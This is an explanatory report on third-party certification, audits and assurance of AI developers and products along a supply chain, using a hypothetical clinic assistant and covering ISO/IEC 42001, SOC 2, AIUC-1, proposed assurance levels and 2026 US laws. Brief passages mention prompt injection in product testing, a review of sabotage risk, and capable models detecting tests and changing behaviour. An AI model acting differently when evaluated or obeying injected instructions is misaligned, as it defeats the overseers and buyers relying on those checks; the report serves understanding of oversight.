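# Third-party certification of AI developers' safety practices, and who gains from it along the supply chain

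## The AI supply chain and what certification means

In third-party certification, an organisation independent of both seller and buyer examines a product, a firm or a way of working, and then states in writing that it meets a named standard. Buyers of electrical goods and packaged food rely on such statements every day. Auditors and standards bodies have begun to offer certification to the firms that train large AI models, and those firms mostly take part by choice. However, the public seldom deals with the firm that trained the model. Several other organisations may stand between that firm and the person who reads the model's output, and most of them can change that output.

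*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines this supply chain as a network of organisations whose dealings with one another relate to building or using AI. An organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The paper calls it a network because one company can hold several positions (OpenAI trains models and also runs a chatbot) and because money and data sometimes flow in circles. It counts about 9,700 organisations, based on over 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. One path through this network is enough to show what certification has to deal with.

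### From the developer to the patient

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer its patients' messages. Patients write to move appointments, ask about side effects or describe symptoms, and the assistant should pass anything urgent to a nurse. Five firms, including the clinic, contribute to each reply.

The developer trains the underlying language model. It chooses the training data and decides which requests the model should refuse, when a new version replaces the old one, and how much to publish about the model's weak points. The only companies above it in the supply chain are its own suppliers, such as chip makers and data firms. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know the limits and known failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them, and this developer does not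 know that the clinic exists.

The cloud host keeps a copy of the model on its computers and rents out access. It controls the machines, their security and which versions customers can still use. It learns about the developer from what the developer publishes and what their contract requires the developer to share, which may not include how the training went.

The next firm in the chain is the gateway, which the clinic may not know exists. It offers one connection to many models, and its software chooses which one answers each patient message based on price, speed or availability. If the usual host is overloaded, a different developer's model may reply. The gateway can observe only the prices, response times and error messages of the firms above it. Each such intermediary adds a dependency and makes the chain harder to follow, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points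 out about AI supply chains in general.

The application builder turns a general model into a product a clinic would buy. It fine-tunes the model, which means training the finished model a little further, in this case on sample messages between patients and clinics. It also writes the assistant's standing instructions and builds the screens that staff use. Fine-tuning can reduce a model's existing dangers or make them worse, according to NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability. The builder can read the developer's documentation and query the model, but it cannot examine the model as it would one of its own. A case study in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a builder that must explain every prediction its product makes. The builder has to combine explanations from the firms above it in the supply chain, and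 the result can become less reliable as the number of layers grows.

Whether the builder counts as a developer depends on how much it changes the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a firm as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what a model can do. The law is less settled. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) treats the point at which a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The clinic's supplier only teaches the model a clinic's tone and routines, so it is an intermediary, like the host and the gateway.

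The clinic is the deployer. It decides which messages the assistant may answer alone, whether a nurse reads the replies before they go out, what patients are told about the arrangement, and when to switch the assistant off. Nobody knows the patients and the work better. But the clinic sees little of the firms above it, only the builder, the builder's contract and perhaps a product sheet. Looking up the other firms would not help much, because even the documents that Cen and colleagues collected leave out private deals.

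The patient controls what she types and whether she phones instead, and the only name she sees is the clinic's. Affected outsiders are people or organisations exposed to harm from the assistant though they neither bought nor used it. If the assistant tells a patient with a fever and a rash that she can go back to work, and she has measles, the colleagues who catch it are affected outsiders. So is a nearby emergency department if the assistant sends it forty people who did not need to come.

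Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of how it works, and they give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the organisation at the end. First, a firm further up may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. For example, the developer may have seen the model confuse two drugs with similar names and told no one. Second, the firm that created the risk may be unaware of it. If the builder's sample messages all came from adults, it might not know that the assistant handles children's doses badly. Third, the risk may exist only in the combination of components. The builder's instructions may work well with the model it tested but badly with the substitute that the gateway picks when demand is high.

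### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

People in the AI industry use terms such as "evaluation" and "audit" rather loosely, though they involve different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, systems, or the organisations that run them. If the builder puts 500 made-up patient messages through the assistant and counts the mistakes, that is an evaluation. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor might look at the same 500 messages but would also ask who wrote them, whether the builder left out any bad results, and whether the version it tested is the one on sale. The criteria have to exist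 before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what evidence to collect. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, has a note to that effect.

Certification requires two steps after an audit has produced its findings. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe them in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. Somebody decides whether the evidence is good enough, and somebody then issues a statement that the object meets the requirements. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it about its own product, and a certification if it comes from a body independent of maker and user. Some programmes add surveillance, which means repeating checks to keep the statement valid, and in others it is optional. Even a sound certificate is not a warranty, because under the ISO/IEC wording, reproduced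 in Gaia-X's *Attestation* for users of a European data-infrastructure project, the assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable where the consequences of a fault are low, where penalties for bad products are adequate, or where somebody can remove bad products from the market. An AI assistant that may have to deal with chest pain fits the first condition poorly, and whether the other two are met depends on the country.

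ISO/IEC also sorts checks by who makes them:

- A first-party check is one that the provider makes of its own product. It stays first-party if the provider hires an outside consultant who works under its control, so the builder cannot turn its internal audit into an independent one by paying someone else to do it.
- A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the product: the clinic, or a purchasing agent that buys for many clinics. Rather surprisingly, ISO/IEC's examples also include regulators that protect consumers.
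- A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. A third party only has to be independent. A certifier that the builder does not control is still a third party even if it hopes for the builder's business next year, so the clinic has reason to ask who pays it.

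Certifiers also have to be checked. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent to do particular tasks. The accreditation body assesses the certifier and does not test the clinic's assistant. In most countries accreditation is voluntary, though many certifiers seek it to show their competence, according to *What is certification?* (2021) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The IAF has since closed. On 1 January 2026 a single new body took over its role and that of its counterpart for laboratories, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditors and then assess one another at the regional and international level.

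### Three certificates for one assistant

The things that a certifier can examine include products, processes, services, data, claims, persons and organisations. For a buyer of AI the distinction that matters most is between an organisation, a process and a product. Suppose a certifier visits the application builder. It could come away with any of these statements:

- The builder of the assistant has a written system for managing AI risks, with a named person responsible for each part, and staff follow it. (organisation)
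- Before the builder released version 3 of the assistant, a clinician reviewed every test conversation. (process)
- Version 3 passes at least 99 of every 100 messages that mention chest pain to a nurse. (product)

Each of these statements could be true while patients come to harm. The trade calls the statement about the organisation a management-system certificate. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the certifier compares the firm's documented policies and procedures with the standard's requirements, within a specific scope, and then audits on a continuing basis whether the firm carries them out. A builder can keep an orderly risk register and still sell an assistant that misses heart attacks. The statement about the process is more closely related to the assistant itself, but it covers only the review, and the clinician may have been tired or too lenient.

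The product statement is the one most patients would want. It specifies a result and lets the builder reach it in any way. It is also narrow and soon goes out of date. It does not cover version 4, messages about a stroke, or replies that the gateway has fetched from another model. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. The AI equivalent is to test the developer's model and treat the result as a finding about the assistant. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) complain in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that AI testing almost everywhere stops at the model and its outputs, and so leaves out who uses the system, on whom, and with what oversight.

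Certification can also establish less about the future than about the past. ISO/IEC uses "verification" for confirming that a claim about something that has already happened is true, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A certifier can verify that the clinician reviewed the conversations, but it can at best validate the claim that the assistant will be safe for this clinic's patients next winter, which gives much weaker assurance.

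### Why outsiders want a certificate

The seller knows more than the buyer. Erlei (2026) observes in *When Life Gives You AI* that complex AI systems can look highly accurate while they make costly errors or hide defects. The clinic could therefore try the assistant for a month, like it, and still learn little about its rare failures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" here. If buyers cannot tell a carefully built system from a careless one with the same marketing, they discount everyone's claims equally, and the careful firm cannot charge for its care. Investors seem to be in the same position. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, while 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample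 is small and covers only one profession, but the results fit the argument.

Asking sellers to publish more can put the most open firms at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a firm which documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that keeps quiet faces no such risk. Voluntary disclosures also go unverified, and some of the evidence should stay private. Brundage and colleagues give the example of developers that withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, since publishing them could help the people they want to stop. A certifier can examine confidential material under agreed terms and publish only a conclusion. Both groups advocate more of this checking, and some of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models, so readers may want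 to discount their enthusiasm a little, though the gap in knowledge exists whether or not certification is the right remedy.

Certification is better suited to some of the hidden risks than to others. An auditor with access to the developer's records could find out that it knew about the confused drug names and kept quiet. An outside reviewer might notice that the builder overlooked children's doses. But the clash between the builder's instructions and the gateway's substitute model appears in neither firm's records, so a certifier that examines one firm at a time could pass them both. Some of the missing knowledge is also at the bottom of the chain. NTIA wanted information to run both ways, with deployers reporting back to developers on refinements and actual effects, but a certificate only passes information down the chain.

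*AI Certification*, a review that draws on management research, warns of two common failures: a firm displays the symbol without putting much of the substance into practice, or the programme does not achieve its own goals. In a supply chain, these failures raise three questions about any certificate behind the clinic's assistant. Is its statement true, given who checked it, what they could see and who chose them? Does it stay true after the host, the gateway and the builder have each done their part and the developer has moved on to a newer model? And who benefits from it: the developer that wins customers, the intermediaries that repeat the claim in their own sales material, the clinic, or the patient, who will probably never see it?

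## What certificates and audits of AI developers examine

The clinic's assistant may come with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an accountant's SOC 2 report, a product certificate such as AIUC-1, or the findings of an outside team that studied the developer's model before release. Vendors tend to display these side by side. But an assessor can find only what the firm shares and the method looks for, and access and methods differ so much that two honest assessors of the same developer could have almost no findings in common.

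### Management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

Certifiers issue AI management-system certificates against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is open to organisations that develop AI and to those that only deploy it, according to a glossary by Fini, an AI vendor. So the developer, the application builder and the clinic could each hold a certificate, which would cover only that organisation.

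The applicant starts by setting the scope, and a firm with ten products may put forward just one. The applicant then hands over its AI policy, its risk assessments and a Statement of Applicability, which lists the standard's controls and gives a reason for each one left out. Nexurion, a consultancy, describes stage 1 of the audit as a review on paper, done after the firm has designed its system but before it has run it. The firm then operates the system for a while, collects records and audits itself.

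In stage 2 the certifier interviews staff and samples the records, usually on site. At the application builder it might pick five entries from the risk register, ask who dealt with each, and look for the dated note. The builder must correct any serious gap before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year to check part of the system, and repeats the full audit before the three years end.

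ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to document how it tests its AI systems and what results it accepts, but it leaves the tests and the pass marks to the firm. The certifier doesn't need to put any questions to the AI system itself. For example, a company might decide that its medical assistant should refer 90 of every 100 messages about chest pain to a nurse. If it records that version 3 referred 91, its paperwork is in order. The certifier may question how the company chose 90, but the standard contains no higher figure that the company must meet.

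Large AI firms took up this certificate early. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from an accredited certifier. Amazon Web Services had done so a few weeks earlier for a few services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models from several developers. Amazon's certificate covers how it runs the service, but not how other companies trained their models.

A certifier that has spent twenty years auditing quality systems in factories may not know what to ask about training data, or recognise a poor answer. The general rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, apply to management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it aims for competence, consistency and impartiality, and for a common basis for accreditation bodies. It came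 out in 2025, after the earliest certificates, including Anthropic's and Amazon's, had been issued. The standard should improve auditors' questions, but audits will still examine the firm's procedures.

### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 attestation, a firm's management describes its system and claims that its controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountant tests the claim and gives a formal opinion on it. The attestation must cover security, and the firm can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they can see the report, which is often long.

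Auditors issue two types of report. Suppose a company that builds an AI assistant requires two engineers to approve every change to the assistant's standing instructions. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists on a chosen date, such as 1 March, and could work as designed. A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly between three months and a year. If the period runs from March to August, the auditor samples the changes engineers made in those months and checks whether each has two approvals. Type 2 is better evidence, since a firm can write a good rule just before the date of a Type 1 audit and ignore it soon after.

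If three of forty sampled changes lack a second approval, a SOC 2 Type 2 report lists them as exceptions, but the auditor may still give a favourable opinion. Buyers who only ask whether a vendor "has SOC 2" therefore miss the most informative part of the report. A report covers a past period and has no expiry date, but buyers customarily want one less than about a year old. The report may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers, which matters a good deal in a supply chain of five firms.

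SOC 2 is relevant to the clinic because patients' messages pass through the builder's computers, where someone could steal them. But the auditor who counts approvals does not check whether the new instructions made the assistant worse at spotting a stroke. A builder could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report for an assistant that no outsider has tested.

### Certificates for AI products

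AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, often by operating other software. The clinic's assistant counts as one if it moves appointments by itself. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that wants to tie certification to insurance.

According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC's certification scheme, the process begins with scoping, after which AIUC staff help the applicant close gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the agent against hostile scenarios, looking for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of other software, harmful replies, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Finally, an auditor weighs the evidence against the standard. Schellman says it only assesses applicants independently and never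 advises them, while AIUC wrote the standard, coaches applicants and runs the tests.

The applicant must disclose more than it would for SOC 2. Sensiba, another audit firm, reports that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can pass. Sensiba also claims that no other certificate for agents is as technically grounded, but it sells these audits, so that claim deserves some caution. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided technical testing takes place at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard, also describes a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls.

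Of the schemes a firm can buy off the shelf, AIUC-1 testing gives the clearest evidence about behaviour, but even thousands of prompts can miss rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous reply to one ordinary message in 10,000, and testers send 3,000 ordinary messages picked at random. The chance that they see no dangerous reply is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. A clinic with 200 messages a day would get such a reply every 50 days on average. Skilled attackers choose their prompts deliberately and find weak points much faster than random testing would. Adversarial testing is therefore good at finding weaknesses someone would exploit on purpose, but less good at finding rare, mundane errors that nobody thought to provoke. AIUC-1 testing also reaches the developer's model only through the agent and doesn't cover the rest of the developer's business.

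UL Solutions, known for its safety marks on electrical goods, certifies products that contain AI against UL 3115, an "outline of investigation", which is UL's name for requirements it uses before a full standard exists. The criteria cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. The first two certificates, which UL Solutions (2026) announced in March, are for the Qcells Energy Management System and a smart-building product, Omniconn Platform 4.0, not for general-purpose language models.

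UL Solutions' AI services currently consist entirely of document review, with no physical testing, according to the company's interview with its specialist Robert Slone. Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems, and UL emphasizes later monitoring and recertification. The certificate covers a product, but the evidence comes from the producer's own files. A buyer cannot tell this from the mark and would have to ask how the certifier examined the product.

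### Audits with access to non-public information

None of these schemes was meant to establish whether a frontier developer is hiding a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would come closer, in which auditors would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They define "frontier" as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of different depth. The levels rank how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, so an audit at a high level could in principle reach a highly critical conclusion.

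At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It sends prompts to several versions, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, reads a limited set of internal papers and interviews a few key people. It accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, including how the company trained the model and what else it is running. An auditor could report, for example, that in three weeks the team found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The team would notice obvious failures, but probably not a capability that takes skill to draw out, a rule that staff ignore, or anything the company chose to conceal.

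An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors see records of past incidents, samples of training logs, accounts of how the company allocated its computing power, and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They repeat some of the company's tests to check whether it ran them as described and reported them fairly. They also derive a statistical signature of the model to check that it is the one the public uses. They still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run.

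At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, with full (white-box) access to the models and authority to investigate anything. Automatic monitoring continues between reviews. The auditors have to assume only that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a thorough sceptic would still not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high. They intend AAL-4 to satisfy that sceptic in uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. At AAL-4, several entirely separate teams inspect sites without notice, and special hardware and tamper-evident logs confirm what the computers have been doing. An evasion technique that nobody has thought of could still get through.

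The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and its survey of the field, which runs to December 2025, supports this. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. Few saw internal documents or the model's reasoning, and companies often updated a system without letting evaluators look again. Evaluators worked under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they studied models much more than the organisations behind them. The paper counts a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper also acknowledges that work at AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

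The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are partly technical. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors need a full account of the developer's computing power, which is hard to produce well, and logs that the company cannot secretly alter. Developers will not open their most valuable files without protection against leaks, and the tools for this are new. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one that lets each side compute on the other's secrets inside a sealed part of a chip, but only on small systems that no customer used. AAL-3 is also hard to organise, since it needs several accredited auditors for years and funding from a source other than the company under audit.

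In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. Each date depended on investment, and they called the last two uncertain. They also gave rough cost estimates of \$300,000 to \$600,000 for AAL-1, \$1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

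### What laboratories commission today

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, has described how those members use outside assessors, and it sorts the work by purpose:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Assessors may repeat a test, review whether a test measures what it should, or read through the argument that leads from the results to the decision to release.
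- Robustness means trying other methods. The assessor brings its own tests, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal would.
- Supplementation means lending expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons, so that it can run its own tests better.

Some of this scrutiny is serious. An outsider who repeats a test may find that the model's score jumps when the wording changes slightly, or that the scoring method is biased. A biosecurity expert might point out that a test of dangerous knowledge measures only textbook microbiology. Still, supplementation is only a first-party check, because the expert works under the developer's control. The Forum also allows the developer's own staff to take part in open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the internal tests.

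The largest difference from an audit is who decides what the assessor sees. The Forum recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Its members decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look, based on what the members judge most useful. An auditor at AAL-3 would have the right to look anywhere. Developers have reason to be cautious, since an assessor with weak security could leak a model that has fewer safeguards than the public one. But a developer that chooses the questions and the files can steer the result without saying anything untrue.

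The Forum acknowledges that assessors rarely get both an identical model and the full original procedure, which exact replication requires. It also notes that document reviews show intended designs and may miss how things work in practice, and that a review describes only one point in time. Its account excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance, so it does little to show whether a company follows its own safety policy.

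### What the developers' own policies promise

Those policies are public, so readers can check them for promises of outside checks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. The median company scored 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

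Most of the scores on third-party verification are worse than that. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive way for outsiders to verify that their security measures are enough to prevent model theft, and each scored 25%. OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 25% on verification of safeguards against misuse, and both can choose whether to bring in outsiders. Anthropic scored 50% for letting third parties repeat its capability tests, which it is also not obliged to do. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression, so the public may never see an evaluator's findings, or may see only part of them.

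Few AI developers make strong commitments to external audit. G42 scored 90% because it commits to a yearly outside audit of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, but its policy limits the reviewer to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it commits to outside checks of its security and safeguards but not to an audit of its whole framework. Five other developers scored between 10% and 25%. The industry's most concrete promises of outside audit therefore look a lot like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which an auditor confirms that the company followed its own procedures.

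Stelling and colleagues describe the limits of the scores. The scores measure what a company has written down, and it may do more or less than that. They show whether a commitment exists but not how good it is, and scoring involves judgment. Companies also revise these documents, sometimes weakening them, so the scores describe the 2025 versions. Two of the raters, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote the AAL proposal, so the two papers' agreement on the need for outside auditors should count as less than two independent opinions.

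### A trial of third-party assurance

There is little evidence so far on what a broad outside examination finds in practice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built at Carnegie Mellon University and tried on two real systems. The assessor identifies the people responsible at every stage, from the manager who wanted the system to the staff who use it and the people it affects, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. The assessor grades the process and the outcome of each stage separately, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives one of four overall grades, the lowest meaning that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

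One system tagged business documents in a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. It also showed the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion.

The interviews revealed problems that testing either model would have missed. At the private firm, managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI and went ahead with little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the employees the tool was meant to help. They received it badly, and the firm never used it. At the agency, a staff member who would use the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people who need homes but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and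 people struggled to answer questions about early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance is probably most valuable at the start, when a bad idea is still easy to drop.

The experts mostly found the method clear and complete, though they judged it after a ten-minute presentation. One thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Three wanted changes for companies that, like the clinic's supplier, build on somebody else's model. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, saying that internal teams know the business better.

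The method is meant to grade outcomes as well as process, but the team did not collect the data, performance figures or documentation of either system, so in effect the pilot tested only the interview part of the method. It assessed two existing systems retrospectively and drew its experts from the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show that assurance improves anything. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance, sponsored the centre that helped to fund the work.

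### The case for examining the firm

| Scheme | Object examined | Access | Validity | Anything about model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm's AI management system | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Three years, with yearly surveillance | No; the firm sets its own tests |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls, mainly security | System description and evidence of design | One date | No |
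| SOC 2 Type 2 | Operation of the same controls | Samples from the whole period | A past period; buyers want a recent one | No |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | Production code, configuration, logs, live tests | 12 months, with tests every three | Yes, for the agent under attack |
| UL 3115 | One product that contains AI | The producer's documents | Depends on monitoring and recertification | Only through those documents |
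| Commissioned assessment | Usually one model or its safeguards | What the developer considers necessary | No set term; a snapshot | Yes, for the version tested |
| AAL-1 | One frontier system | Prompts to several versions, a few internal papers | Short; stale after material changes | Yes, apart from well-hidden capabilities |
| AAL-2 | Several systems and company practice | Internal records, staff, partial access to model internals | Longer, with some monitoring | Yes, and whether the public uses the same model |
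| AAL-3 and AAL-4 (not yet feasible) | The whole company | Everything, continuously | As long as monitoring continues | Yes, including undisclosed models |

The table's last column seems to make a conclusive case for testing products, because the two most established schemes provide no evidence of how the assistant behaves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue similarly that people trust a car because of how it performs on the road, and that a good production process matters only as a means to that performance. They want certificates to cover outcomes for the people an AI system affects.

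Brundage and colleagues make the best argument for examining the whole company rather than individual models, although they are writing about audits, not certificates. An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company, and they describe several ways this can happen. A developer has dozens of models, including research versions, previews for partners and variants for single customers, and the auditor is likely to see the best-behaved one. The same model becomes riskier when somebody gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe individually may be unsafe together. A company with a well-guarded public product may also store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. Some of these risks come from models that are never sold,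 so a scheme that tests products does not cover them.

Governance findings also stay relevant for longer, because a test result applies to one version of a model while a rule about who may approve a release still applies to the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance in depth once or twice a year and checking behaviour automatically and continuously, because the two change at different speeds. Tests are also becoming less dependable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and METR has concluded that testing before release is no longer enough. Models cannot alter governance records such as meeting minutes in this way, although managers can tailor them for an audit.

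Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's governance, models and computing hardware together. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines only the governance, mostly through documents the firm chose to write. Certifying procedures alone also makes sense only if firms with good procedures end up with safer AI. Kim and colleagues call this a widely accepted premise and do not try to prove it. Their document-tagging case is consistent with it, since poor consultation came before the tool failed, but it is one case, and they already knew the outcome. They leave to future work the study that would settle the question, which would follow teams with and without assurance for several years and compare the resulting systems.

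## Who requires the audit, chooses the auditor and pays

A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report picks an assessor from several that sell the same service, agrees the scope and pays for the work. The clinic can refuse to buy an assistant that lacks a certificate, and a purchasing agent for two hundred clinics might persuade the application builder to get one. But neither is likely to get an auditor into the developer's offices, which requires either a law or an invitation from the developer. The White House and several American states took up the matter in 2026, but so far they have done more about whether an audit takes place than about who picks the auditor.

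### Who can demand an audit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A commentary in the National Law Review sets out its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats get particular mention.
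2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and the monitoring work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and is not supervised by any agency. It does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may sell it. She also thinks evaluators' objectivity deserves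 scrutiny if they helped design the controls they review. That would raise a question about Schellman's partner AIUC, which coaches the applicants it tests.

California regulated auditors before requiring any audits. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state approves to assess AI systems or models. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for approving IVOs and its procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets no deadline for approving the first IVO and does not require any developer or deployer to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

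An applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the firms it would assess. An IVO may charge those firms market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it need not report its findings.

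One earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state AI safety commission, and an older one would have given certified developers some protection in court. Legislators dropped both provisions, according to the legislative summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission and of the minimum standards the state would have written, but it still considered a California framework for IVOs premature.

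Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law covers audits of compliance with state law, so an evaluator that only measures whether a model is dangerous may not need to register. Auditors register by supplying information and paying a fee, which is a lower bar than approval under SB 813. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

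Illinois is the only state so far to require audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The clinic's application builder presumably earns far too little to come under the rule.

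Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses its auditor without state approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and restrict its note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

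The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act, which mostly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. A clean report would therefore mean that the company had followed its own rules and met some reporting duties.

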